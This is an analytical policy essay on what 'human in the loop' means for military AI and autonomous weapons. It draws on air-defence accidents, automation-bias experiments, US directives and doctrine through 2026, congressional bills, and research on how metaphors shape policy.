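Feldman and colleagues show how much a person's control depends on the display. They imagine a large, slow aircraft that identifies itself as civilian but appears to be making a hostile approach. The enemy has been faking such signals. The system could declare the aircraft hostile and lock on to it, or declare it friendly and open a channel to warn it. It could also offer a ranked list of options, or show only the raw data. The person decides in all four designs. Feldman and colleagues expect that if the right option is often at the top of the ranked list, a user under time pressure will start to choose it automatically and become a "rubber stamp", even though they think this design may look like the best version of a human in the loop.

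The number of targets adds to this problem. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, by Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who said of Lavender that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were waiting. At the 20 seconds per target that Lavender's reviewers reportedly spent, one person would need 200 hours to review 36,000 names. At ten minutes each, the review would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

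Hill and Gerras predict that people in this position will improvise. They may accept whatever the machine recommends, change its settings without permission, or bundle many small decisions into one approval. Hill and Gerras argue that bundling turns a human in the loop into a human on the loop in practice, even if the force keeps the old label.

Under the default test, an officer who receives a bundle of fifty targets is still in the loop for the bundle, because doing nothing prevents all fifty strikes. But the officer no longer makes a separate decision about each target. An accurate description would have to give the size of the bundle and say whether the officer could remove one target without rejecting the rest. If an overworked operator instead changes the settings so that the software handles more cases automatically, the default itself changes for those cases, and the operator's superiors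 may not know.

### Ten seconds and one veto

Two weapons with the same label and identical screens and software can still differ in how much time the operator has to act. In an example with invented numbers, a rocket will hit a base in 10 seconds. The base's gun will fire at the last moment unless somebody stops it, so the human is on the loop of selecting and attacking. For simplicity, the gun hits instantly. The picture reaches the operator 1 second late, and the operator needs 6 seconds to check that the object is a rocket and not a friendly aircraft.

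The operator finishes after 7 seconds and can veto the shot with 3 seconds to spare. If a superior officer also has a veto but starts reviewing the case only after the operator has finished, and needs another 6 seconds, the second review would end at 13 seconds, after the gun has fired.

In general, if *T* is the time available, *d* the delay and *r* the time for one review, then *n* reviews in sequence are possible only if

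*d* + *n* × *r* ≤ *T*.

With these numbers, 1 + 6*n* can't exceed 10, so *n* can be 1 but not 2. The same limit applies when one operator has to check two rockets in turn. The human is on the loop in every version, even if the gun must fire at least 4 seconds before impact, which cuts *T* to 6 and leaves too little time for one review.

The base could let the operator and the superior look at the picture at the same time, so that both would finish at 7 seconds and either could stop the gun. It could also require approval before firing, but then the rocket would land if one reviewed the picture after the other. Each change affects who lives, but a label that records only the default would reflect only the approval requirement.

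The operator also needs enough time for the right kind of check. ARI, an American AI policy group, describes an operator who has time to read the software's confidence score of 94 per cent, but not to find out what accounts for the other six. She cannot check whether the radio signal comes from the ship in the picture, or whether the software was trained on ships of that type. She approves the strike, and the system records her approval.

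The shooting down of Flight PS752 shows how little a real crew may be able to do. On 8 January 2020, two missiles from an Iranian Tor-M1 air-defence system hit the Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. According to the air-defence study *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the operator had about ten seconds to interpret data from a short-range radar that did not give a full picture of the air traffic. He tried to get authorisation from his superiors but could not reach them because of jamming or heavy network traffic, so the second review failed for a different reason than in the invented example, where there was too little time.

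It is not certain which mode the Tor-M1 was in. Iran claimed that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think this points to manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would not have confused them. If they are right, a human was fully in the loop and made the fatal mistake. The case therefore shows that the label "in the loop" gives little protection when a frightened crew has ten seconds and an incomplete picture, but it does not show that the machine was to blame.

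### The Patriot crews in 2003

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot crews can run the system in manual, semi-automatic or automatic mode, and in at least the Tornado case, the crew launched the missile. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. It sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and received no reply, and the aircraft met all the criteria for an attack.

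The two aircraft were among the Patriot's 11 engagements in the operation, a rate of 18 per cent that the US Army called unacceptable. A third case nearly occurred on 25 March, when a battery locked its radar on to an American F-16. The pilot took the battery for an enemy and attacked it.

These figures are alarming, but with only 11 engagements, one mistake more or fewer would change the rate by about 9 percentage points. Nobody ran the same batteries without crews for comparison, so the figures cannot show whether the humans made things worse, made no difference or prevented other mistakes. Feldman and colleagues list excessive trust in the system among the causes. The crews were also shown a wrong classification and had little to check it against, so even a sceptical operator might have fired.

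Bode and Watts also chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often air-defence crews correct the machine, but they are better evidence about what an operator needs. Bode and Watts conclude that the operator must understand how the system identifies targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's decision. An operator may have a veto without meeting any of these conditions.

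The Army responded with new rules that required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the Air Force before firing. Bode and Watts quote a judgement that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because short-range ballistic missiles arrive too quickly. The crews were in the loop both before and after the change, which protected friendly aircraft but made Patriot less useful against missiles.

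### What experiments have found about people and automation

Laboratory studies can make the comparison that was missing in Iraq. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They varied how much control people kept, and then the system failed. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. Those who kept more control lost less of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss came mainly from the change from working on the problem to passively watching the system work on it.

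They called this the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem, but Wilson and colleagues point out that the term referred mainly to a loop of information. A person can be out of that loop and still have the formal power to approve every attack. If the finding transfers to C-RAM, an operator who has watched the system classify a thousand rounds correctly may need longer than usual to make sense of the first aircraft it misclassifies. The 6 seconds per review assumed in the invented example would then be too low for the errors that review is meant to catch.

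In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn studied when people defer to a machine. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An introductory course might therefore make operators rely on the machine more, so a force would have to test its training before assuming that it helped.

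The participants were members of the public with no training on the system or months of experience using it. Soldiers may learn where their equipment fails, but they may also see it succeed so often that they stop checking for failures. The experiment is good evidence that deference varies with what people know, but it can't be used to estimate how much a Patriot crew would defer.

Much more evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, combinations of people and AI performed about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, which is a small effect. They also performed better on average than people alone, which is the relevant comparison for a force that currently has no AI.

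Adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better at the task, but when people were better, the combination outperformed either alone. A likely explanation is that people who are better than the AI can tell which of its suggestions to accept, while those who are worse sometimes overrule it when it is right.

For weapons, this suggests dividing the work by who is better at each part. Software tracks a mortar round better than any person, so an operator who corrected the gun's aim would make it miss more often. A person with a good view may be better at recognising a surrender, and could then use the machine's warnings without deferring to them. A single label for the whole weapon hides this difference, because the same operator may improve one part of the task and worsen another.

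Wilson and colleagues infer from the meta-analysis that better AI models may lead to worse outcomes, but this is true only in a limited sense. The meta-analysis compared human-AI combinations with the better partner working alone, so as AI improves, a team may fall further behind the AI alone while still making fewer mistakes than before.

### How far civilian results apply to weapons

The direction of these findings is more likely than their size to transfer to weapons. Soldiers, like civilians, have limited attention and lose track of work they no longer do. But an enemy tries to deceive the software, which seldom happens in laboratory tasks, and a wrong answer may kill the operator or someone else. Fear could make a crew more careful or lead it to fire at an airliner. Military training could reduce automation bias, while a culture of obedience could increase it.

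Kahn rejects the idea that placing a human in front of a machine makes it safe. But she argues that armed forces may manage the risk better than companies, because they can control who uses a system, train those users rigorously, test the equipment and draw on decades of experience with highly automated systems. The Patriot crews belonged to an institution with these advantages, so the advantages alone are not enough to manage the risk.

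Algorithmic selection may also change how operators see targets. Hill and Gerras describe research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which participants assessed job applicants. Participants who believed that an algorithm had selected an applicant judged that person more robotic, and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, than did participants who believed that a human analyst had made the selection. If officers respond to algorithmic target lists in the same way, a human reviewer might bring less compassion to the decision than people expect. The effect may not carry over to decisions about killing, though, because they differ greatly from hiring decisions.

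Research from 2025 and 2026 has produced more arguments than measurements. Wood and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Paul Lushenko on trust in AI within the US military. It used a conjoint design, in which people judge hypothetical options that differ in several features. Such a design can show which features make people trust a system, but not whether they would notice when it had picked the wrong house. In 2026, Wilson and colleagues still listed how often people override AI or give in to it as questions for future research.

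Armed forces could answer these questions for their own weapons. They could plant known mistakes among the targets a crew reviews in an exercise, such as a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder, and count how many the crew catches. They could repeat the exercise with 6 seconds per target and then with 60, and with one target at a time and then with fifty in a bundle, to measure how much the human contributes under each condition. The crew would be "in the loop" every time, so the label would not reflect any difference in the results.

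## Loop terms in United States doctrine and official statements

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop when a weapon uses force, although Pentagon officials sometimes say that American policy does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the requirement a myth and notes that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the Directive. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the Directive in 2023, and he says the omission was intentional.

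The importance of an official's words about the loop depends on where they appear. Policy, such as the Directive, binds the department until someone changes or waives it. Doctrine guides commanders on how to fight. A press statement creates no rule, but it may be all the public hears. The table lists the main texts and statements by date.

| Date | Text or speaker | Kind | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
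| 2012, revised 2023 | Directive 3000.09 | Policy | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| 2020 | General Terrence O'Shaughnessy | Statement | People should move from in the loop to on it |
| 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | Policy | A human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions |
| 2024 | Craig Martell | Statement | Doubts that a human can be in every loop |
| October 2024 | White House framework on AI in national security | Policy | AI must not replace the human in the loop for nuclear decisions |
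| April 2026 | Joint targeting publication | Doctrine | A human in the loop now, and perhaps AI acting under human monitoring later |
| June 2026 | Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | Policy | AI must be "controllable" |
| June 2026 | Pentagon official | Statement | A human is "always in the loop" |
| June 2026 | Senate committee's defence bill | Proposed law | Human judgement, supervision and a means of intervention |

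For conventional weapons, the loop terms appear in doctrine and in statements, but the binding policy avoids them.

### The requirement that the Directive does not contain

According to Horowitz, many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed the 2012 Directive banned autonomous weapons, while some campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. He says others wrongly believe the Directive restricts research and prototypes, though the first senior review takes place only when a weapon is about to enter formal development. Horowitz thinks these beliefs discourage people from building weapons the policy allows, but he does not name a programme they delayed.

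The belief in a loop requirement persisted after his article. In mid-2026 a Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS that the department maintains in the Directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The outlet's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also quotes the official as saying that having a human in the loop for critical operational decisions is an established policy.

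This is hard to reconcile with the Directive, under which an autonomous weapon needs no operator once activated. The official could be right only if activating the weapon is enough to put the operator in the loop, but then the assurance would not rule out any autonomous weapon that a person switches on.

Horowitz attributes the confusion to the difference between two levels of war. At the operational level, a commander always approves the mission and sends the forces, so there is always a human in the loop. At the tactical level, where one weapon attacks one target, there may be no human in the loop. An official thinking of the commander can therefore reassure a listener who imagines an operator with a button, without either noticing the misunderstanding. Horowitz also recalls a senior Air Force official who departed from policy by promising "meaningful human control" over the use of force,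 a phrase the American government has consistently opposed.

Horowitz would replace loop terms with "human judgment", meaning an informed human decision before the use of force. His example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that a person normally controls directly. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to automatic. Horowitz counts two human judgments here, neither of them about a particular missile. The commander decides to protect the ship with this gun, and the operator decides to change the mode.

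The Phalanx only defends its ship, so Horowitz also imagines a later version of the Air Force's uncrewed wingman that may attack enemy bombers without further approval. A commander has authorised these attacks for the mission and is accountable for the result. The wingman in the earlier example, which misidentified an airliner as a fighter, could also have had such a commander.

If any decision before launch counts as judgment, every weapon that someone uses deliberately will meet the requirement, and the new term will be as meaningless as the old one. Horowitz partly avoids this problem by requiring the decision to be informed. He also expects oversight to vary with the setting, so an autonomous tank, which could encounter almost anything on the ground, would need much more than a missile in a clear sky. But the public cannot tell from the word "judgment" how much the commander knew.

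### Nuclear weapons

American policy does use the phrase for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, commits the government to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end their use. Horowitz finds the phrase awkward even here, but thinks it arguably makes sense because these weapons are so destructive and the government needs to be clear that the decision is made at the highest level.

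The commitment extends well beyond the president's own decision. "Informing" would include the work of a warning officer such as Stanislav Petrov, and "executing" would include the work of the people who carry out a launch order. The review does not state what any of these people must do, so a warning officer who passed on every computer alert without checking it would still be in the loop.

The Biden administration turned the commitment into a prohibition in October 2024. Its framework for AI in national security, which accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from the same actions. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum does not mention nuclear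 weapons.

The explicit prohibition on agencies probably lapsed with the framework, but this does not show that the government has abandoned the commitment. The Nuclear Posture Review is a separate document, and the new memorandum provides for a classified annex that may cover the subject.

### Speed and the number of loops

Some officials have used loop terms to argue for more automation. In 2020 General O'Shaughnessy, who led the command responsible for defending North America, called for people to move from *in* the loop to *on* the loop so that forces could act faster. His proposal makes sense only if the two terms describe different arrangements, so it supports the view that the labels are useful.

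Giving the operator a veto instead of requiring their approval saves time on a single target only if the weapon fires before the operator has finished checking. In the earlier example of a gun defending a base, the operator needed 7 seconds to receive the picture and check it. If the gun needs approval, it can fire after 7 seconds. If it waits 7 seconds for a possible veto, it fires no sooner.

The time saved is easier to defend when many targets arrive together. With a fixed one second plus six seconds per check, an operator who has to approve ten shots would need 61 seconds. If the software handles the clear cases and the operator checks only two doubtful ones, the total falls to 13 seconds. This depends on the software identifying which cases are doubtful. In Iraq in 2003, the Tornado met all of the Patriot system's criteria for an attack, so the software would not have classed it as doubtful.

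Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, doubted in 2024 that a human could be in every loop. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, since nobody needs to approve each correction to a drone's course. The doubt is more serious for loops that end in an attack, although a force can still require approval for every attack if it accepts that some approvals will come too late. It would therefore be more useful for officials to say which loops need a person than to promise a human "always in the loop."

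### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, provided AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. It rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions.

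According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, Anthropic argued that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could eventually answer the first argument, but the second would apply however reliable the software became.

Directive 3000.09 also has no "fully autonomous" category. Its operator-supervised weapons attack unless someone stops them, so they might not count as fully autonomous, but the human does not make the final decision in the sense of approving each attack. Just Security describes a wider disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. If a contract used the term without defining it, the two parties could interpret their agreement differently.

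The Directive allows autonomous weapons after review, so "any lawful use" may include them. If policy required a human in the loop, the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's limit on these weapons and given up little. It may have rejected the limit simply because it objected to a company deciding what its forces can do, not because it planned to put Claude in such a weapon. This explanation is supported by the June memorandum, which requires the government to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which its personnel depend.

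That memorandum also orders agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, since it refers to a repeated pattern of conduct and allows exceptions of up to a year.

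The disputed safeguard would not have covered much of what the armed forces reportedly did with Claude. NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, but many people were presumably working at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. If people approved these attacks, no fully autonomous weapon was involved, however much the software shaped their choices.

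### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how the American armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. It is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text and reported on it in June.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It predicts that these will develop into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

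A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

The doctrine differs from the common definition of a human in the loop, which depends on who approves the use of force. The passages that Bloomberg quotes refer instead to who initiates the action.

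| Arrangement | Common definition | April 2026 doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| An officer finds a target and orders the strike | In the loop | In the loop |
| Software proposes a target and an officer approves the strike | In the loop | Unclear, because proposing might count as initiating |
| Software starts an attack that an officer can stop | On the loop | AI initiates with human monitoring |
| An officer launches a weapon that then chooses its own target without a radio link | Out of the loop | Arguably in the loop, because a human initiated the action |

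The last row matters most for the official's promise. If launching a weapon counts as initiating the action, the Pentagon could field weapons that choose their own targets and still say a human is in the loop. The second row leads to the opposite misunderstanding. A reader could be alarmed that AI will initiate actions when the doctrine might mean only that software will suggest a target before an officer asks for one.

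"Monitoring" is ambiguous too, because a person can monitor an attack without being able to stop it. The quoted passages leave unclear whether the human would have a veto.

The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true of June 2026, since the doctrine also describes a human in the loop as current practice. The official spoke in the present tense and limited the promise to critical operational decisions, so software could initiate minor actions, such as pointing a satellite at a suspicious building, without breaking that promise. The official's other claim, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, is true only under a narrow reading of "AI", because the Phalanx can do both in automatic mode. An official could argue that the Phalanx is not AI because it follows rules from the 1980s.

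The official's "always" conflicts with the doctrine if it is a promise about the future, because a force that adopts completely autonomous systems will no longer have a human in the loop when those systems select and attack targets. The official could keep the promise only by applying "loop" to the operational level, where a commander approves the mission.

The doctrine is more cautious than these passages suggest. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area. It also acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting says that automation cannot replace human thinking.

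Some targeting experts hope that more AI would help the people who approve strikes. The new edition, which expands the guidance on protecting civilians, became public weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that the school was listed as a military facility, apparently because of outdated data. Software that compared target lists with public maps could flag such an entry for a person to examine. Without this warning, an officer who approved the strike would have been in the loop but would have had little reason to refuse.

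### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update and, if so, how it describes human involvement. The department could have revised the Directive without publishing the new version, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Under the memorandum, the updated Directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policies, including one that AI systems must be controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

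This resembles a human on the loop but is looser. Corrective action might mean calling off an attack or repairing the software after the weapon has hit the wrong target. If the Pentagon adopts the strict reading, a weapon that loses its radio link after launch may not count as controllable, because nobody can monitor it. Yet Horowitz argues that the armed forces need autonomous weapons because they may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. A revised Directive would have to explain how a commander can control a weapon without being able to contact it, perhaps through limits set before launch.

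The revision could also cover more than weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain, including software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring systems such as Prometheus and FIRESTORM within the rules, but the Pentagon would have to decide which parts of a large network need senior review.

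The memorandum also requires an annual review of the Directive. Pentagon directives normally come up for review every ten years, according to Horowitz. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that AI policy can be out of date within six months. More frequent reviews would let officials respond to new weapons sooner but also give them more chances to weaken a requirement without much public attention. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. He fears that taking people out of the kill chain would make it easier to kill and so easier to go to war.

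### British and Chinese wording

The memorandum mentions human oversight only in its accusation that competitors have little regard for it. China's official wording does leave the country much freedom. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal systems that run without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of them. If a weapon must have all of these features to be unacceptable, then any weapon that can be stopped after it starts is acceptable.

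Britain's 2022 defence AI policy called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Like the American standard, the British one lets the necessary human role vary with the circumstances, but the British text is more explicit that human involvement may end before the attack begins.

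Neither China's standard nor Britain's depends on a person's place in the loop. The wording is also a poor guide to how either force would use a weapon. China could keep its operators in close control of weapons that its definition does not restrict, and a British commander could set careless limits.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has mostly left the human's role in conventional attacks to the Pentagon. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, titled "Notification of waivers", concerns cases in which the Pentagon waives requirements of the Directive. A notification lets legislators know that officials have skipped a review, but it gives the operator no additional control.

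The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and would require weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data to monitor the system;
- a method for intervening in or ending its operation;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

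The bill describes something close to a human on the loop without using the phrase. It also requires some of the information that a supervisor needs, which the label does not. But the Arms Control Association reports that the committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons.

The bill could allow very different weapons depending on when intervention must be possible and what counts as a method of termination. Horowitz describes a missile that searches for its target after launch and that nobody can overrule. If the bill required a means of intervention until impact, it would rule out this missile and most weapons designed to work under jamming. The missile could be allowed if a timer that ends its search after ten minutes counts as a method of termination.

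The bill also covers some software that is not part of a weapon. According to NOTUS, it would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement. The ban could apply to a program that ranks targets even if the Directive does not. However, the bill does not describe what the judgement would involve, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name might still claim to have exercised it.

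The committee would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of nuclear weapons. The ban is firmer than the Nuclear Posture Review because it would be law, but it covers less, since the review also extends to the actions that inform the president and to decisions to end nuclear use. For example, the ban might not apply if AI filtered satellite data and showed the president only the signs of an attack, because the president would still make the decision to launch. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a separate ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

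The committee's text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about changes to the Directive, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans make the decision to use force.

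A law would be harder to change than a directive that officials review every year, but someone would still have to enforce it. The committee would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. He assigned a team called Project Agincourt to set it up, named after the battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army.

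*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memorandum that the team issued on 30 November. The Pentagon is to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027, and the command should start work by 1 October. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. As Vincent quotes it, the mission does not mention what people will decide once these systems are in use.

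Sources disagree on how much of this needs a new law. Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. According to the November memorandum, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

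The Senate committee's bill would create a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with somewhat weaker purchasing powers. This command would also develop doctrine. Its officers would then have to give practical instructions to crews who hear from the Pentagon that a human is always in the loop but read in the targeting doctrine that AI may one day initiate the action.

The services are moving ahead without that doctrine. On 1 October the Army ordered faster work on "autonomous fires", combat vehicles and teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, which it wants to field by the 2028 financial year. "Autonomous fires" could mean a gun that loads and aims itself at a target an officer has chosen, or one that also chooses the target. The Directive would class the first as semi-autonomous and the second as autonomous, so whether the weapon needs senior review will be unclear until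 the Army says which it means.

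## Whether wording changes beliefs and policy

Under Directive 3000.09, whether the US Army's new guns need a senior review depends on who chooses the target, not on the name "autonomous fires". But if the Directive defined "semi-autonomous" differently, different weapons would need a review. A defined term in a rule is therefore likely to have very different effects from a name in an announcement.

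In *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026) call terminology "an instrument of command authority" in wars fought with machines. They argue that the definition of autonomy determines who is responsible, how oversight works and how a force manages escalation.

Annett and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that loose wording leads people to ask the wrong questions. They distinguish automatic machines, which respond to a trigger in a fixed way, from remote ones, which a person steers, and autonomous ones, which interpret their surroundings and choose what to do. A commander who hears that a remotely controlled drone is "autonomous" may expect it to keep working under jamming. If a drone can select targets but its makers call it "remotely operated", the commander may not ask what it will do by itself. They want the Pentagon to adopt a standard vocabulary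 and to describe each part of a machine separately in its purchasing documents.

The strong claim rests on confusing a word with the rule that contains it. A definition assigns responsibility only if someone with authority puts it in an order, a contract or a policy, and a different word with the same definition would then work equally well. For example, Annett and colleagues write that military doctrine emphasises "meaningful human control", a phrase the American government opposes, but their mistake does not change what the Directive requires.

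The weaker claim is more plausible, because a commander who never asks about jamming can lose a drone even if every rule is sound. But the essay contains no data and no example of a commander making either mistake.

### Five routes from metaphor to policy

*AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas from the legal research institute LawAI, describes five stages at which a metaphor can affect a technology. The metaphor can influence what people invent, how researchers study the effects, what governments decide to regulate, how they design the policy, and how legislators and courts treat the result.

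His example from Soviet science resembles the dispute over tools and teammates. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns in the Soviet Union attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to regard computers only as "tools to think with". They worked more on managing large systems than on humanlike machines, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to build "machines that think".

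The contrast doesn't show that the metaphor caused the difference. The political campaign that discredited the comparison with humans could also have driven scientists away from the research, whatever they called it. Maas also notes that philosophers' objections to the metaphor did not affect the early development of Soviet computers, because the state and the armed forces prized the machines.

A metaphor can also affect who studies a machine. If officials describe an uncrewed aircraft as a weapon, they will probably consult lawyers and arms-control experts, who ask whether it can tell soldiers from civilians. If they describe it as a teammate, they are more likely to hire psychologists, who ask whether pilots trust it. Both questions are useful, but a programme that funds only one kind of expert may leave the other question unanswered.

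The campaign against "killer robots" tests whether a vivid name can put a weapon on the agenda. Maas reports an argument that campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines succeeded partly by emphasising the horrible injuries these weapons cause, and that this approach has worked less well for autonomous weapons. The November 2026 review conference fits this argument, since it ended without a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. However, powerful states may simply have had less to lose by giving up blinding lasers.

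The choice of comparison is most likely to matter in court, because a judge often has to put a new machine in an existing category before applying the law to it. Maas describes lawsuits in which artists call image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Others compare the software to an art inspector who measures a picture, which suggests that the software copied nothing. Crootof found that the same machine could be lawful as a weapon but unlawful as a combatant. But lawyers choose comparisons that help their clients, so a comparison may persuade a judge without having shaped the lawyer's own view.

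### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 American students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and asked what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but both versions gave the same crime figures. Students who read the beast version were more likely to propose enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, while those who read the virus version were more likely to propose social reform. Only 3 per cent named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report.

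Four further online experiments tested how this worked. A single word at the start of the report was enough to produce the difference. The difference disappeared when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, so the word apparently has to describe the crime. The metaphor also affected which topic people chose to investigate, but only if it came before the rest of the report. In later experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*) found that metaphors still influenced people who chose from a list of solutions.

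Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found that calling crime a "beast", a "virus" or a "problem" made no significant difference to readers' opinions. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with a total of 1,790 participants, and added "problem" as a neutral version. Without a neutral version, researchers can't tell whether the beast, the virus or both have changed people's minds. In the two experiments that recorded opinions before and after reading, all versions of the report increased support for enforcement. Three of the four experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, so Steen and colleagues made the last one about four times as large.

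Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement came from one answer, developing neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had rated it 59 on average in the earlier research, but a new sample in 2014 rated it 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of the other team's data with their own, the virus readers appeared to favour enforcement more under the old classification, the opposite of the prediction. When they counted neighbourhood watch as reform, 34.0 per cent of the beast readers and 29.6 per cent of the virus readers chose enforcement.

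An effect that changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer is not very convincing. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment that dropped that answer and had people choose between more street patrols and better education. The table compares the main results. The percentages for the 2014 experiment are people's first choices under the old classification.

| Experiment | Answers counted | Beast readers choosing enforcement | Virus readers choosing enforcement |
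|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, metaphor repeated in the report | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word at the start | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, one word at the start, choosing a topic to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, one word at the end, choosing a topic to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| 2014, the largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, patrols or education | 521 | 61% | 53% |

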